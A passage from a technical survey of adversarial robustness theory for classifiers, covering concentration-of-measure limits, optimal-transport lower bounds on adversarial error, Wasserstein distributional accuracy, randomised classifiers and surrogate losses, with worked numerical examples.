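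The mistake is in a comparison of norms. A change of at most ε in every coordinate has an ℓ_2 length of at most ε√p, so the ℓ_∞ ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ_2 ball of radius ε√p. The proof uses the opposite inclusion, as if an attacker limited to ε per coordinate could make every change of ℓ_2 length ε√p. In the counterexample that would mean raising x_1 by 10. (The inclusion in the proof does hold for ℓ_q norms with q ≤ 2, so the corresponding bound for ℓ_1 attacks stands.)

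The original bound still holds for ℓ_∞, but without any gain from dimension. The largest change to any coordinate never exceeds the ℓ_2 length of the perturbation, so an ℓ_∞ attacker with radius ε can do everything that an ℓ_2 attacker with the same radius can. For normally distributed data, no better bound holds in general, because a half-space defined by one coordinate is equally far away in both norms.

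Some classifiers are vulnerable at the smaller scale, such as the earlier one that averages 10,000 weak features. Its ℓ_∞ distances are exactly √p = 100 times smaller than its ℓ_2 distances. Dohmatob tested the corollary on similar simulated data, where every feature is normally distributed and equally informative about the label, and a network's accuracy collapsed past the predicted radius. But a good classifier tends to use all the features when they are interchangeable, so this test could not reveal the error in the corollary.

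Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one classification problem, every accurate classifier is vulnerable at this scale. The problem has many weak features of the same kind, with means ηy, where η is about 1/√p, plus one feature that equals the label y with probability 70% and −y otherwise. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this problem has adversarial accuracy of at most 7δ/3 at ℓ_∞ radius 2η.

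In the proof, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, so that the weak features of an example with label y look like those of label −y. Only the first feature still distinguishes the two. It equals y in 70% of the attacked examples and in 30% of genuine examples with label −y. A classifier is therefore at most 7/3 times as likely to answer y on the attacked examples, where y is correct, as on the genuine ones, where it is an error. Errors on genuine examples have probability δ on average, so accuracy under attack is at most 7δ/3. For a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, this is about 2.3%.

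Dohmatob presents this theorem as a special case of the general one. But a lower clean error relaxes the limit in Dohmatob's theorem, while in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues it forces a lower adversarial accuracy, because only the fragile features can push the error below 30%. The two-valued feature also violates T_2, since it splits each class into two separate clusters.

### Whether image data concentrate

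Dohmatob looked for signs of concentration in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The experiment applied ℓ_∞ attacks of increasing radius to a small convolutional network with 98% clean accuracy. The network's accuracy fell slowly at first, then rapidly beyond a certain radius, and ended at chance level. Dohmatob takes this as a hint that the theorem applies more widely than the proofs show, but says a firmer conclusion would require more extensive experiments.

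The result is weak evidence. The theorem covers every classifier with a given error rate, and the fragility of a single network could equally be due to poor training. Any classifier's accuracy curve bends in this way if most of its inputs lie at similar distances from an error. Dohmatob also gives no estimate of σ for the digits, so there is no predicted radius to compare with the measured one, and any prediction would rely on the faulty ℓ_∞ corollary. A better test would be to look for a network with the same clean error that keeps its accuracy well past the predicted radius.

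Photographs probably have a large σ, because they vary a great deal in some directions, such as overall brightness, and T_2(σ²) implies that the standard deviation of the data is at most σ in every direction. This bound holds because reweighting μ slightly in favour of one direction moves its mean by an amount proportional to the variance in that direction, and T_2 limits how far the mean can move.

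A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that the average brightness of the images in a class has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ℓ_2 standard deviation along the direction in which all pixels brighten together is then 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, so σ is at least 5.5. For an error rate of 5%, ε_h is then at least 13.6. Changing every number by 8/255, the usual limit for attacks on this data set, moves an image an ℓ_2 distance of only 1.7.

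The same calculation suggests what a robust set of errors looks like. Suppose that brightness is normally distributed and a classifier is wrong only on the brightest 5% of images. An attacker who can change each pixel value by 8/255 can raise the average brightness by 0.031, about a third of a standard deviation. This increases the error from 5% to only 9.2%.

To estimate concentration directly, researchers search for such sets systematically. They look for the smallest probability that the ε-neighbourhood of a set can have if the set itself has probability at least α. This value is the lowest adversarial error that concentration alone permits for a classifier with clean error α. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the term intrinsic robustness for the highest robustness that any classifier can achieve on a data set.

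*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) gave the first general method for estimating this quantity from samples and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. In most settings, it found a large gap between the error of the best robustly trained models of the time and the limit implied by concentration. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the neighbourhood of the best set found contained 18.1% of the images.

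Prescott and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓ_p-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, reduced this figure to 6.3% for the same α. Concentration therefore does not rule out an adversarial accuracy of 93.7%, which is close to the clean accuracy of 1 − α. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these data sets. For comparison, the CIFAR-10 model that Le and colleagues attacked had an adversarial accuracy of 55.5%, although its clean error of 15.4% is also higher than the α in this estimate.

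Apart from sampling error, the true limit is at least as favourable as the estimate from any set that a search finds, and a better search can only improve the estimate. Prescott and colleagues construct a classifier that gives the true label everywhere except on the chosen set of images, but they leave open whether a learning algorithm could find this classifier. Their construction also counts an altered image as an error only if the classifier disagrees with the true label at the image's new position, so it leaves out any difficulty that comes from classes lying close together.

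Another objection is that the errors trained networks make may not be the ones that best preserve robustness. The brightest images may form an ideal error set, but a network is more likely to fail on images whose content is ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues for this reason that a realistic limit has to take the labels into account. Restricting the search to plausible error sets can lower the limit on accuracy but not raise it, so part of the gap between 93.7% and the measured accuracies could reflect the kinds of errors networks make.

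Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. For inputs in the unit ball with the ℓ_2 norm, they prove that if some classifier has a small adversarial error, at least one class must have nearly all of its mass in a set of very small volume. They call such a class concentrated, which is a different property from concentration of measure.

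These limits come from the geometry of high dimensions. An input is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it receives the same label, so safe inputs lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to their class. In 3,072 dimensions, removing a shell of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 leaves 0.99^3,072 of its volume, about four parts in a hundred trillion. Data spread evenly over the ball would nearly all lie in the shell, so a robust classifier is possible only if most of the data lie outside the shell.

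Small volume alone isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small set. If the sets are also well separated, a classifier can give each one a wide margin and make almost no errors. Such data can satisfy T_2 with a small σ, and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of a class is then fragile. The theorem doesn't rule out a more accurate classifier that is robust on the same data, as in the two-spheres example.

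## Limits for the best possible classifier

The concentration bounds assume that a classifier makes some errors on clean data, so they do not constrain one that makes none. Such a classifier can still be vulnerable if the classes lie close together, because an attacker can then make examples of different classes look alike. The resulting limits depend only on how the classes are distributed and hold for every classifier.

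### Examples that an attacker can merge

Suppose two classes are equally common, with class-conditional distributions P_+ and P_−. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) considers pairs of examples, one from each class. If the two inputs are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, so it gets at least one of the two examples wrong.

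A coupling of P_+ and P_− sorts all the examples into such pairs. If a share s of the pairs are at most 2ε apart, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least s/2. The coupling with the most close pairs gives the best bound, and Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains it:

least adversarial error = ½ (1 − min over couplings of P(d(X_+, X_−) > 2ε)).

The minimum is an optimal transport cost, where the cost for a pair of points is 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise. When ε = 0, it equals the total variation distance between the classes, and the formula gives the lowest possible clean error. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* also expresses the optimal error as a transport cost and finds the optimal couplings for normal, uniform and triangular distributions.

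Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, uses the threshold ε instead of 2ε, which gives a valid but weaker lower bound. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, the bound is 4.0%, while the true optimum is 6.7%. In spaces where every two points have a midpoint, the bound is exact only for an attacker with radius ε/2, although Dohmatob describes it as exact without that restriction.

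### Four points on a line

Let the negative examples lie at 0 and 4 and the positive ones at 3 and 9, each with a quarter of the probability.

| Radius ε | Opposite examples at most 2ε apart | Least adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 0% |
| 0.5 to just under 1.5 | 4 and 3 | 25% |
| 1.5 to just under 2.5 | 4 and 3, 0 and 3 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 4 and 3, 0 and 3, 4 and 9 | 50% |

At ε = 2 there are two close pairs, but both contain the positive example at 3. A coupling can use the mass at 3 only once, so at most half of the pairs are close, and the formula gives ½(1 − ½) = 25%. A classifier that answers "negative" below 6.5 attains this value. It is wrong about the example at 3 but right about the others, because an attacker can move the example at 4 only to 6 and the one at 9 only to 7. At ε = 2.5, the coupling can pair 0 with 3 and 4 with 9. Both pairs are close, so no classifier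 does better than guessing.

The same construction works for any finite set of equally weighted examples. A line joins every two examples of opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the largest number of lines without a common endpoint equals the smallest number of examples that together touch every line. The best classifier allows errors on those examples. No lines join the remaining examples, so the balls of radius ε around those of opposite classes do not overlap, and the classifier can label all of these balls correctly.

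### Gaussian classes and photographs

For two normal classes with the same covariance matrix and opposite means, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best attack shifts each class towards the other by a fixed vector. In the running example with ε = 0.5, this turns N(2,1) and N(−2,1) into N(1.5,1) and N(−1.5,1). No classifier can tell these apart with an error below Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%. The sign classifier has this adversarial error, so its adversarial accuracy of 93.3% is the best possible. By the same argument, the sign classifier is optimal at every radius up to 2, where the shifted classes coincide.

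Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the limit for pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The robustly trained networks of the time fell further short of the limit as the radius grew, and this gap grew most on CIFAR-10.

The minimum error computed from a sample is, on average, at or below the true minimum, because the best classifier for the sample can be fitted to its particular points. In high dimensions, two sampled photographs are rarely within 2ε of each other, even if the underlying distributions overlap after an attack. Dohmatob notes that the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate can grow exponentially with the dimension. A minimum error of zero on a sample therefore doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists for the population.

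### A limit specific to W_1

The central inequality holds for each classifier, so the best distributional accuracy is at most the best adversarial accuracy at the same radius. In the Gaussian example, no classifier has a distributional accuracy above 93.3% at ε = 0.5, for any Wasserstein order. This limit does not account for the distributional attacker's ability to move some inputs farther than ε.

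The Wasserstein distance between the classes also gives a lower bound on the adversarial error. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction (W_p(P_+, P_−)/(2ε))^p of the pairs in the optimal coupling for W_p are more than 2ε apart, so the adversarial error is at least ½(1 − (W_p(P_+, P_−)/(2ε))^p). Dohmatob gives this bound with ε in place of 2ε. The version with 2ε is trivial until 2ε exceeds the distance between the classes. In the Gaussian example this distance is 4 for every order p, so the bound is trivial until ε exceeds 2, where guessing is already optimal.

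Against the W_1 attacker, the distance between the classes limits accuracy at every positive radius. The argument is a short calculation rather than a published theorem, though Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, analyse attacks of the same kind. Take the optimal coupling for W_1(P_+, P_−), choose a random share θ of its pairs, and move both members of each chosen pair to their midpoint. Every moved input travels half the distance between the members of its pair, so the average movement over all examples is θW_1(P_+, P_−)/2. The attacker can therefore afford

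θ = 2ε / W_1(P_+, P_−)

as long as ε is at most W_1(P_+, P_−)/2. A share θ of the examples now lies at places where the two labels are equally likely, and every classifier is wrong about half of them. Hence

error ≥ ε / W_1(P_+, P_−) for every classifier.

In the Gaussian example, W_1(P_+, P_−) = 4, so the error at ε = 0.5 is at least 12.5%. This bound also holds for the per-class ball because the attack moves both classes by the same average amount. At order p, the attacker can merge a share (2ε/W_p(P_+, P_−))^p of the pairs, which makes the error at least half of that share. In the Gaussian example, the W_2 bound is 3.1%, which is weaker than the 6.7% bound from the pointwise attacker.

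The attacker can force a higher error by merging the closest pairs instead of a random selection. In the four-point example, W_1(P_+, P_−) is 4, so at ε = 0.25 the bound gives an error of 6.25%. But merging the examples at 3 and 4 also takes an average movement of 0.25 and forces an error of 25%.

In the Gaussian example, the best choice at ε = 0.5 is to merge the positive and negative inputs between −1.87 and 1.87. This uses the whole budget and mixes 44.8% of all examples. Every classifier then has an error of at least 22.4%, which lowers the cap on W_1 accuracy from 87.5% to 77.6%.

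### Separated classes

Suppose that examples with opposite labels are always at least a distance Δ > 0 apart. A classifier can then have perfect adversarial accuracy at any radius less than Δ/2, because it can correctly label the whole ball of that radius around each example. But if W_1(P_+, P_−) is finite, no classifier can have perfect W_1 accuracy at any radius ε > 0, because the error is at least ε/W_1(P_+, P_−). By the bound for order p, the same is true of every finite order.

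In the earlier example, all positive inputs lie at 1 and all negative ones at −4. At ε = 0.5, a classifier with its boundary at −1.5 has an adversarial accuracy of 100%. The classes are 5 apart, so no classifier has a W_1 accuracy above 90% at this ε.

For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the ℓ_∞ distance between two images is at most 1. Therefore, W_1 between any two classes is at most 1, and the error is at least ε. For two equally common classes at ε = 8/255, no classifier can exceed a W_1 accuracy of 96.9%, even if an attacker who moves every image by at most 8/255 can never cause an error.

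This difference arises because labels stay fixed even when inputs move far. So for well-separated classes, the limit on W_1 accuracy is a property of the measure, not evidence that the task is hard.

### Who moves first

The attacker moves second in the definition of distributional accuracy, as in the game described in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023). The merging attacks do not depend on the classifier, so an attacker could carry them out before the learner moves. An attacker who has seen the classifier can do at least as much damage, and possibly more.

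The pointwise attacker gains no advantage from moving second when the inputs are vectors of real numbers. Pydi and Jog prove that the game then has a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one classifier and one pair of distributions in the W_∞ balls such that neither player gains by changing strategy. In the Gaussian example, these are the sign classifier and the two shifted normal distributions. This attacker can shift every input by up to ε without penalty.

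The W_1 budget limits the average distance that inputs move, and the error it allows depends on whether the attacker moves before or after the boundary is chosen. In the example with the classes at 1 and −4, an attacker who moves first has to bring two examples from opposite classes together to cause one error. An attacker who knows the boundary can cause an error by moving a single input just across it. With the boundary at −1.5, every input is 2.5 away from it, so a budget of 0.5 causes an error of 0.5/2.5 = 20%, twice the 10% that the attacker who moves first can cause. Any other boundary is closer to one of the classes and allows more errors.

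A randomised classifier removes the attacker's advantage. Suppose it answers "positive" with probability (x + 4)/5 for x between −4 and 1, and the attacker knows these probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. The classifier makes no errors on clean inputs. Moving an input by a distance r raises its probability of error by at most r/5, so an average movement of 0.5 raises the error to at most 10%. This equals the lower bound, so the classifier is optimal. If the attacker could see the draw before moving the inputs, the attacker would regain the advantage.

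Xie and colleagues prove that, for any two classes with finitely many training points and a W_1 ball around each class, the best worst-case error of a randomised test is the same whether the test or the distributions are chosen first. In one example, the first class has a single training point at −2, the second has points at 1 and 3, and both radii equal 1. The optimal test assigns an input at 1 to the first class with probability 0.4, although the only training point there belongs to the second. If that training point is at 2 instead, the test assigns an input at 2 to the first class with probability 0.2. Both probabilities lie on a straight line from 1 at −2 to 0 at 3.

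The Gaussian example shows how large the effect can be. For a deterministic classifier, the W_1 error is the minimum over u of the average of F up to u plus ε/u, so a lower robustness curve can never give a higher W_1 error. The sign classifier has the lowest possible F at every radius up to 2. At ε = 0.5 the minimum lies at u = 1.86, and therefore no deterministic classifier improves on its W_1 accuracy of 55.7%. (Values of u above 2 do not change this, because F is at least 50% there for every classifier and the expression stays above 44.5%.)

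Suppose the probability of answering "positive" rises linearly from 0 at x = −1.87 to 1 at x = 1.87. The clean error is 9.0%. The slope is 0.268, so a budget of 0.5 adds at most 13.4 percentage points, for a total of 22.4%. This equals the error under the merging attack, so the optimal worst-case accuracy for randomised classifiers is exactly 77.6%.

| Attacker at ε = 0.5 | Classifiers allowed | Best possible accuracy |
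|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Deterministic or randomised | 93.3% |
| W_1 | Randomised | 77.6% |
| W_1 | Deterministic | 55.7% |

Researchers have disagreed about whether randomisation helps against pointwise attacks. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) claim that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one and that no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic. Neither claim holds for the pointwise attacker in the Gaussian example, because the merging argument also covers randomised classifiers and the sign classifier already attains the limit. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, however, their randomised defence kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training.

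*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that the best classifier against the pointwise attacker is essentially unique if, under some optimal attack, the points where both classes are equally likely have probability zero. In the Gaussian example, however, the best W_1 attack puts 44.8% of the examples at such points. Every way of labelling these points is equally good against that distribution, but the choice determines how much the attacker can gain by switching to another distribution.

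### More than two classes

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, extend the theory to K classes. In their model, a transport cost penalises the adversary, in place of a fixed budget. They prove that, under mild conditions on the cost, the order of play does not affect the optimum if the learner may use randomised classifiers. They also state, without giving the details, that a cost proportional to the p-th power of the distance corresponds to a W_p ball, but they give no explicit formula for its radius.

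Once the adversary has moved the classes, the best classifier picks the class with the most mass at each point. Its accuracy is therefore the total mass of the smallest measure that covers all the moved classes. The adversary tries to keep both this total and the transport cost low. With K classes, the solution merges groups of up to K examples, each from a different class, at a point that minimises their combined transport cost, so with two classes it merges pairs.

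Recent work has mainly extended these results to more classes and other losses, as in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025). Le and colleagues study distributional accuracy at finite orders, but for given classifiers rather than the best possible one.

### The price in clean accuracy

The best classifier under attack may not be the best on clean data. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, study this conflict for the W_2 attacker in three models. They assume unlimited data, so any trade-off they find is not caused by a small sample. In each model they look for the Pareto-optimal predictors, those for which no other predictor in the class lowers one risk, clean or adversarial, without raising the other.

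Their first model is linear regression with squared error, where the worst-case risk has a closed form:

worst-case risk = (√(standard risk) + ε‖θ‖_2)².

The vector θ contains the regression coefficients. Large coefficients raise the worst-case risk because they amplify changes to the inputs, so the Pareto-optimal predictors shrink them, as ridge regression does. Suppose that y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that ε = 0.5. A coefficient of 1 minimises the standard risk at 1.00 and has a worst-case risk of 2.25. A coefficient of 0.42 lowers the worst-case risk to its minimum of 1.87 but raises the standard risk to 1.33.

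The second model has two normal classes with means μ and −μ, a common covariance matrix and linear classifiers that pass through the origin. Two numbers determine the W_2 error. One is how many standard deviations the class mean lies from the boundary, and this number alone determines the clean error. The other is the standard deviation of a class measured perpendicular to the boundary, in the distance that the attacker uses. (The printed formula for the W_2 error lacks a factor of ½ in the budget term, so its values belong to a radius √2 times as large.)

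If the attacker uses the ℓ_2 distance and the features are independent with equal variance, the second number is the same for every classifier. The classifier that weights the features in proportion to μ then minimises both errors, so there is no trade-off. The paper's introduction states this for ℓ_2 in general, but the proof requires an identity covariance matrix. The result also applies only to linear classifiers. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the randomised classifier above has a higher W_1 accuracy than the sign classifier (77.6% against 55.7%) but a lower clean accuracy (91.0% against 97.7%).

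With the ℓ_∞ distance, the trade-off can be severe. Suppose one feature has mean 2y, where y = ±1 is the label, and 100 others have mean 0.2y, all independent with standard deviation 1. At ε = 0.2, a pointwise attacker can shift the mean of each weak feature to 0, so the best classifier under this attack ignores them. The formulas for linear classifiers give the following accuracies.

| Classifier | Clean | Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | W_2, ε = 0.2 |
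|---|---|---|---|
| All features, weighted by their means | 99.8% | 89.8% | 47.8% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

Dropping the weak features lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but it raises accuracy by 6.6 points against the pointwise attacker and by 38.7 points against the W_2 attacker.

Mehrabi and colleagues plot the trade-off curves for data with ten features. A larger budget lengthens the curve, because the best classifier on clean data then differs more from the best one under attack. Correlation between the features shifts the curves irregularly, depending on how μ is aligned with the covariance matrix. The curves come from minimising weighted sums of the two errors, a method that finds every Pareto-optimal classifier when the risks are convex. The error count is not convex in the classifier's parameters, so the plots may omit some Pareto-optimal classifiers,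 but every exact minimiser of a sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal.

The third model is regression with a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and fixed. The target is a random quadratic function of ten inputs, and the networks have between 250 and 1,000 hidden units. Wider networks have lower standard and worst-case risks, but the trade-off curve does not get shorter. The curves use a first-order approximation of the worst-case risk, so they are informative only for small budgets.

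## Training for distributional accuracy

A learner who trains against the pointwise attacker looks for the classifier with the highest adversarial accuracy at radius ε, while one who trains against the W_1 attacker looks for the classifier with the highest distributional accuracy. The two learners can choose different classifiers from the same data.

The Gaussian example shows how much the pointwise and W_1 criteria can differ at the same radius. At ε = 1, the sign classifier has a pointwise error of 15.9%, the lowest possible, but its W_1 error is 67.6%. A classifier that answers "positive" for every input misclassifies half of the examples, and moving inputs can't add errors, so its worst-case error is 50% at every radius. The W_1 error of the sign classifier reaches 50% at ε = 0.61, and the formula for the W_1 error implies that no deterministic classifier gets below 50% beyond that radius.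 Between radii of 0.61 and 2, the sign classifier is therefore optimal under the pointwise criterion, while the constant classifier is optimal under the W_1 criterion. A sensible W_1 training radius has to be much smaller than a pointwise one.

### Maximum margin at small radii

For a finite training sample and a small enough ε, Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe the W_1 optimum exactly. Let ρ* be the lowest training error of any classifier in the class under study. Call the smallest distance to error among the examples that a classifier gets right its margin, and let γ* be the largest margin among the classifiers with training error ρ*. Finally, let ρ̄ be the next value above ρ* that a training error could take. If 0 < ε < (ρ̄ − ρ*)γ*, then

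lowest worst-case error = ρ* + ε/γ*,

and the classifiers that attain it are exactly those with training error ρ* and margin γ*. With so small a budget, the attacker cannot fully convert even one more example against such a classifier. A classifier with more training errors is already worse before any attack, and among the others the attacker gains ε divided by the margin, so the largest margin wins.

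The four equally weighted points from the previous section are negative at 0 and 4 and positive at 3 and 9. Every classifier that labels points negative below a boundary and positive above it gets at least one of them wrong, so ρ* = 25%. The largest margin is 2.5, with the boundary at 6.5, so the theorem applies up to ε = 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625.

| Boundary | Margin | Pointwise error at ε = 0.5 | W_1 error at ε = 0.5 |
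|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 25% | 56.3% |
| 6.5 | 2.5 | 25% | 45% |

The pointwise criterion can't distinguish between these classifiers, because all their margins exceed 0.5. The training algorithm determines which one a learner gets. For linearly separable data, Ho-Nguyen and Wright cite results by Charles and colleagues and by Li and colleagues showing that gradient descent on a convex approximation of the pointwise problem reaches a margin of ε, but the bound on the number of steps grows as ε approaches γ*. Getting close to the maximum margin this way requires setting ε close to γ*, which is unknown in advance. The W_1 criterion selects the maximum-margin classifier at every radius below the threshold.

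That threshold is very low for large samples. With N equally weighted examples it is γ*/N, so 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.1 give a threshold of 0.00001. The common choice ε = 1/√N would be 0.01 in this case, which is a thousand times larger.

### Conditional value-at-risk at larger radii

Above the threshold, the W_1 criterion no longer looks only at the nearest example. It looks at the average distance to error among a share ρ of the examples, those closest to an error. This average is the conditional value-at-risk of D at level ρ, a measure from finance, where it describes the average outcome in the worst cases. Its formal definition also covers shares that split an example:

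CVaR_ρ(D) = sup over t > 0 of { t + (1/ρ) E[min(0, D − t)] }.

Suppose five equally weighted examples all have distance 2 under classifier G, and have distances 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 under classifier J.

| Share ρ | CVaR under G | CVaR under J | Budget to reach error ρ, G | Budget to reach error ρ, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 2 | 2.67 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
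| 100% | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The budget columns equal ρ times the conditional value-at-risk. G has the larger margin, and its W_1 error is lower than J's up to ε = 0.8 and higher beyond that. At ε = 1, the W_1 attacker causes an error of 50% on G and 45% on J, while the pointwise attacker causes no errors on G and 20% on J.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove the general statement. For a level ρ below 1, let ε be ρ times the largest CVaR_ρ that any classifier in the class achieves. If this ε is positive and finite, the lowest worst-case error at radius ε is ρ, and the classifiers that attain it are exactly those with the largest CVaR_ρ. If G and J are the only candidates, ρ = 60% gives ε = 1.6. At that radius, J has a worst-case error of 60% and G has 80%.

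The radius ε determines ρ, so the learner doesn't choose ρ separately. A larger ε raises the optimal error, so the average covers more of the examples. For separable data, the criterion therefore moves from the margin at very small ε towards the mean distance to error at large ε.

### Linear classifiers and the ramp loss

For linear classifiers, the W_1 problem takes a form that resembles ordinary regularised training. Let the classifier return the sign of ⟨v,x⟩ + a. Its distance to error is

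D = max{0, y(⟨v,x⟩ + a)} / ‖v‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures movement. The dual of ℓ_2 is ℓ_2 itself, and the dual of ℓ_∞ is ℓ_1, the sum of absolute values. By the duality formula, the learner has to minimise λε + E[(1 − λD)_+] over v, a and λ. Multiplying v and a by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier, so one can rescale them to w = λv/‖v‖_* and b = λa/‖v‖_*. Then ‖w‖_* = λ, and λD is the positive part of y(⟨w,x⟩ + b). The problem becomes

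minimise ε‖w‖_* + E[L(y(⟨w,x⟩ + b))],

where L is the ramp loss: L(r) = 1 for r ≤ 0, 1 − r for r between 0 and 1, and 0 for r ≥ 1.

The direction of w and the offset b determine the boundary, while the length of w serves as the multiplier λ. In the Gaussian example at ε = 0.5, the solution is b = 0 and w = 1/1.86 ≈ 0.54, and the objective equals the W_1 error of 44.3%. When w = 0, the classifier gives every input the same label.

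The ramp loss is not convex. It equals 1 at r = −1 and 0 at r = 1, but at the midpoint r = 0 it is 1, above the average of 1/2. A descent method may therefore stop at a local minimum. Mixed-integer programming can find the global minimum, but only for limited sample sizes. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the corners of the ramp, replace the norm penalty with a squared ℓ_2 penalty, and run standard descent methods.

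In their first experiment, the inputs came from two normal distributions and a Laplace distribution, and the sign of the first coordinate gave the label. They ran the method from 20 random starting points on each of ten data sets per setting and looked for the sample size at which all starting points led to the same solution. This took 800 to 1,600 examples with 5 features and 6,400 to 12,800 with 40, so the required sample size grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

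Their theorem explains part of this. It assumes unlimited data, no offset b, a squared penalty and a density that depends only on distance from the origin. If a linear classifier with direction w* labels the data perfectly, the only stationary point away from the origin is a positive multiple of w*. (At the origin, moving towards w* lowers the objective.) This is an easy case because, by symmetry, w* has the lowest robustness curve at every radius among linear classifiers through the origin, so it is optimal under both the pointwise and W_1 criteria. The theorem doesn't cover data where the two criteria favour different classifiers.

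A second experiment compared the ramp loss with the hinge loss, max{0, 1 − r}, which is convex and keeps growing as r falls. Ho-Nguyen and Wright gave about 5%, 10% or 15% of 10,000 training examples the wrong label and moved them farther from the true boundary. On clean test data, the hinge-loss classifier's error rose sharply, while the ramp-loss classifier's error changed little. The ramp-loss classifier also had at least as high a conditional value-at-risk at every level. The results differ because an example with r = −100 contributes 101 to the hinge loss but only 1 to the ramp loss. The experiment mainly tests resistance to bad training labels rather than to attacks on test inputs.

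### Surrogate losses

For neural networks, D has no formula. Gradient descent can't minimize the error count directly, because the count is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label.

This changes what the attacker does. In logistic regression, the loss is log(1 + e^(−r)), with r as above. With labels fixed, the worst-case average loss over a W_1 ball is the ordinary average loss plus ε‖w‖_*. Selvi and colleagues extend this to training against both attackers, with labels that may change at a finite transport cost. The pointwise attacker lowers every r by α times a dual norm of w, and the problem stays convex. But the penalty ε‖w‖_* doesn't depend on how many examples lie near the boundary. As r falls, the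 loss rises most steeply for examples that are already misclassified, with a slope of magnitude 0.12 at r = 2, 0.5 at r = 0 and 0.88 at r = −2. The attacker therefore gains most by pushing misclassified examples farther into the wrong region, whereas an attacker who maximizes the number of errors doesn't move them.

For networks, the worst case over a ball is usually intractable even with a surrogate loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix the price λ instead of the radius and minimise

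E[ max over x′ of { loss(Y, f(x′)) − λ d(X, x′)² } ],

where f(x′) denotes the network's output. Each training step first moves the inputs uphill on the penalised loss and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss at the new positions. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough, the curvature of the squared distance outweighs that of the loss, so the inner problem has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. A large λ corresponds to a small radius, however, so this assurance covers only small shifts. The radius is a result of training: it is the root mean square distance that the attack moves the inputs.

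Bui and colleagues (2022) connect this approach to pointwise training in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. If the transport cost is zero up to distance ε and infinite beyond it, the penalised problem is ordinary pointwise training. Bui and colleagues obtain several standard methods as special cases, then soften the hard limit to get distributional versions, which they report improve on the originals.

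### When the surrogate ranks classifiers wrongly

Even an exact solution of the worst-case surrogate problem would not settle which classifier has the higher distributional accuracy. Le and colleagues ask which losses rank classifiers by worst-case loss in the same order as by worst-case error, for every finite data set and every positive radius. For every order p, their answer is only losses of the form

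loss = b_y + a × (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), with a > 0,

where the offset b_y depends only on the true label. The offset is harmless because the attacker cannot change the class frequencies, so it adds the same constant for every classifier.

Cross-entropy fails this condition because it also rewards confidence. Suppose there are two labels, and a model gives the true one a probability of 99% on nine tenths of the examples and 40% on the rest. Its error is 10% and its average cross-entropy is 0.10. A model that gives the true label 60% everywhere makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.51. To extend such reversals to positive radii, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and keep each model's output constant in a large ball around each point. The attacker can then move only a negligible share of the mass to places where the output differs.

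Their other theorem shows how large the reversal can be. Suppose ε = 1, p = 1, there are two labels, and all of the data is at one point with one label.

| Model | Probability of the true label | Worst-case cross-entropy | Distributional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.9%, except 50% at a single point 1.01 away | 0.686 | 1% |
| Second | 50.1% everywhere | 0.691 | 100% |

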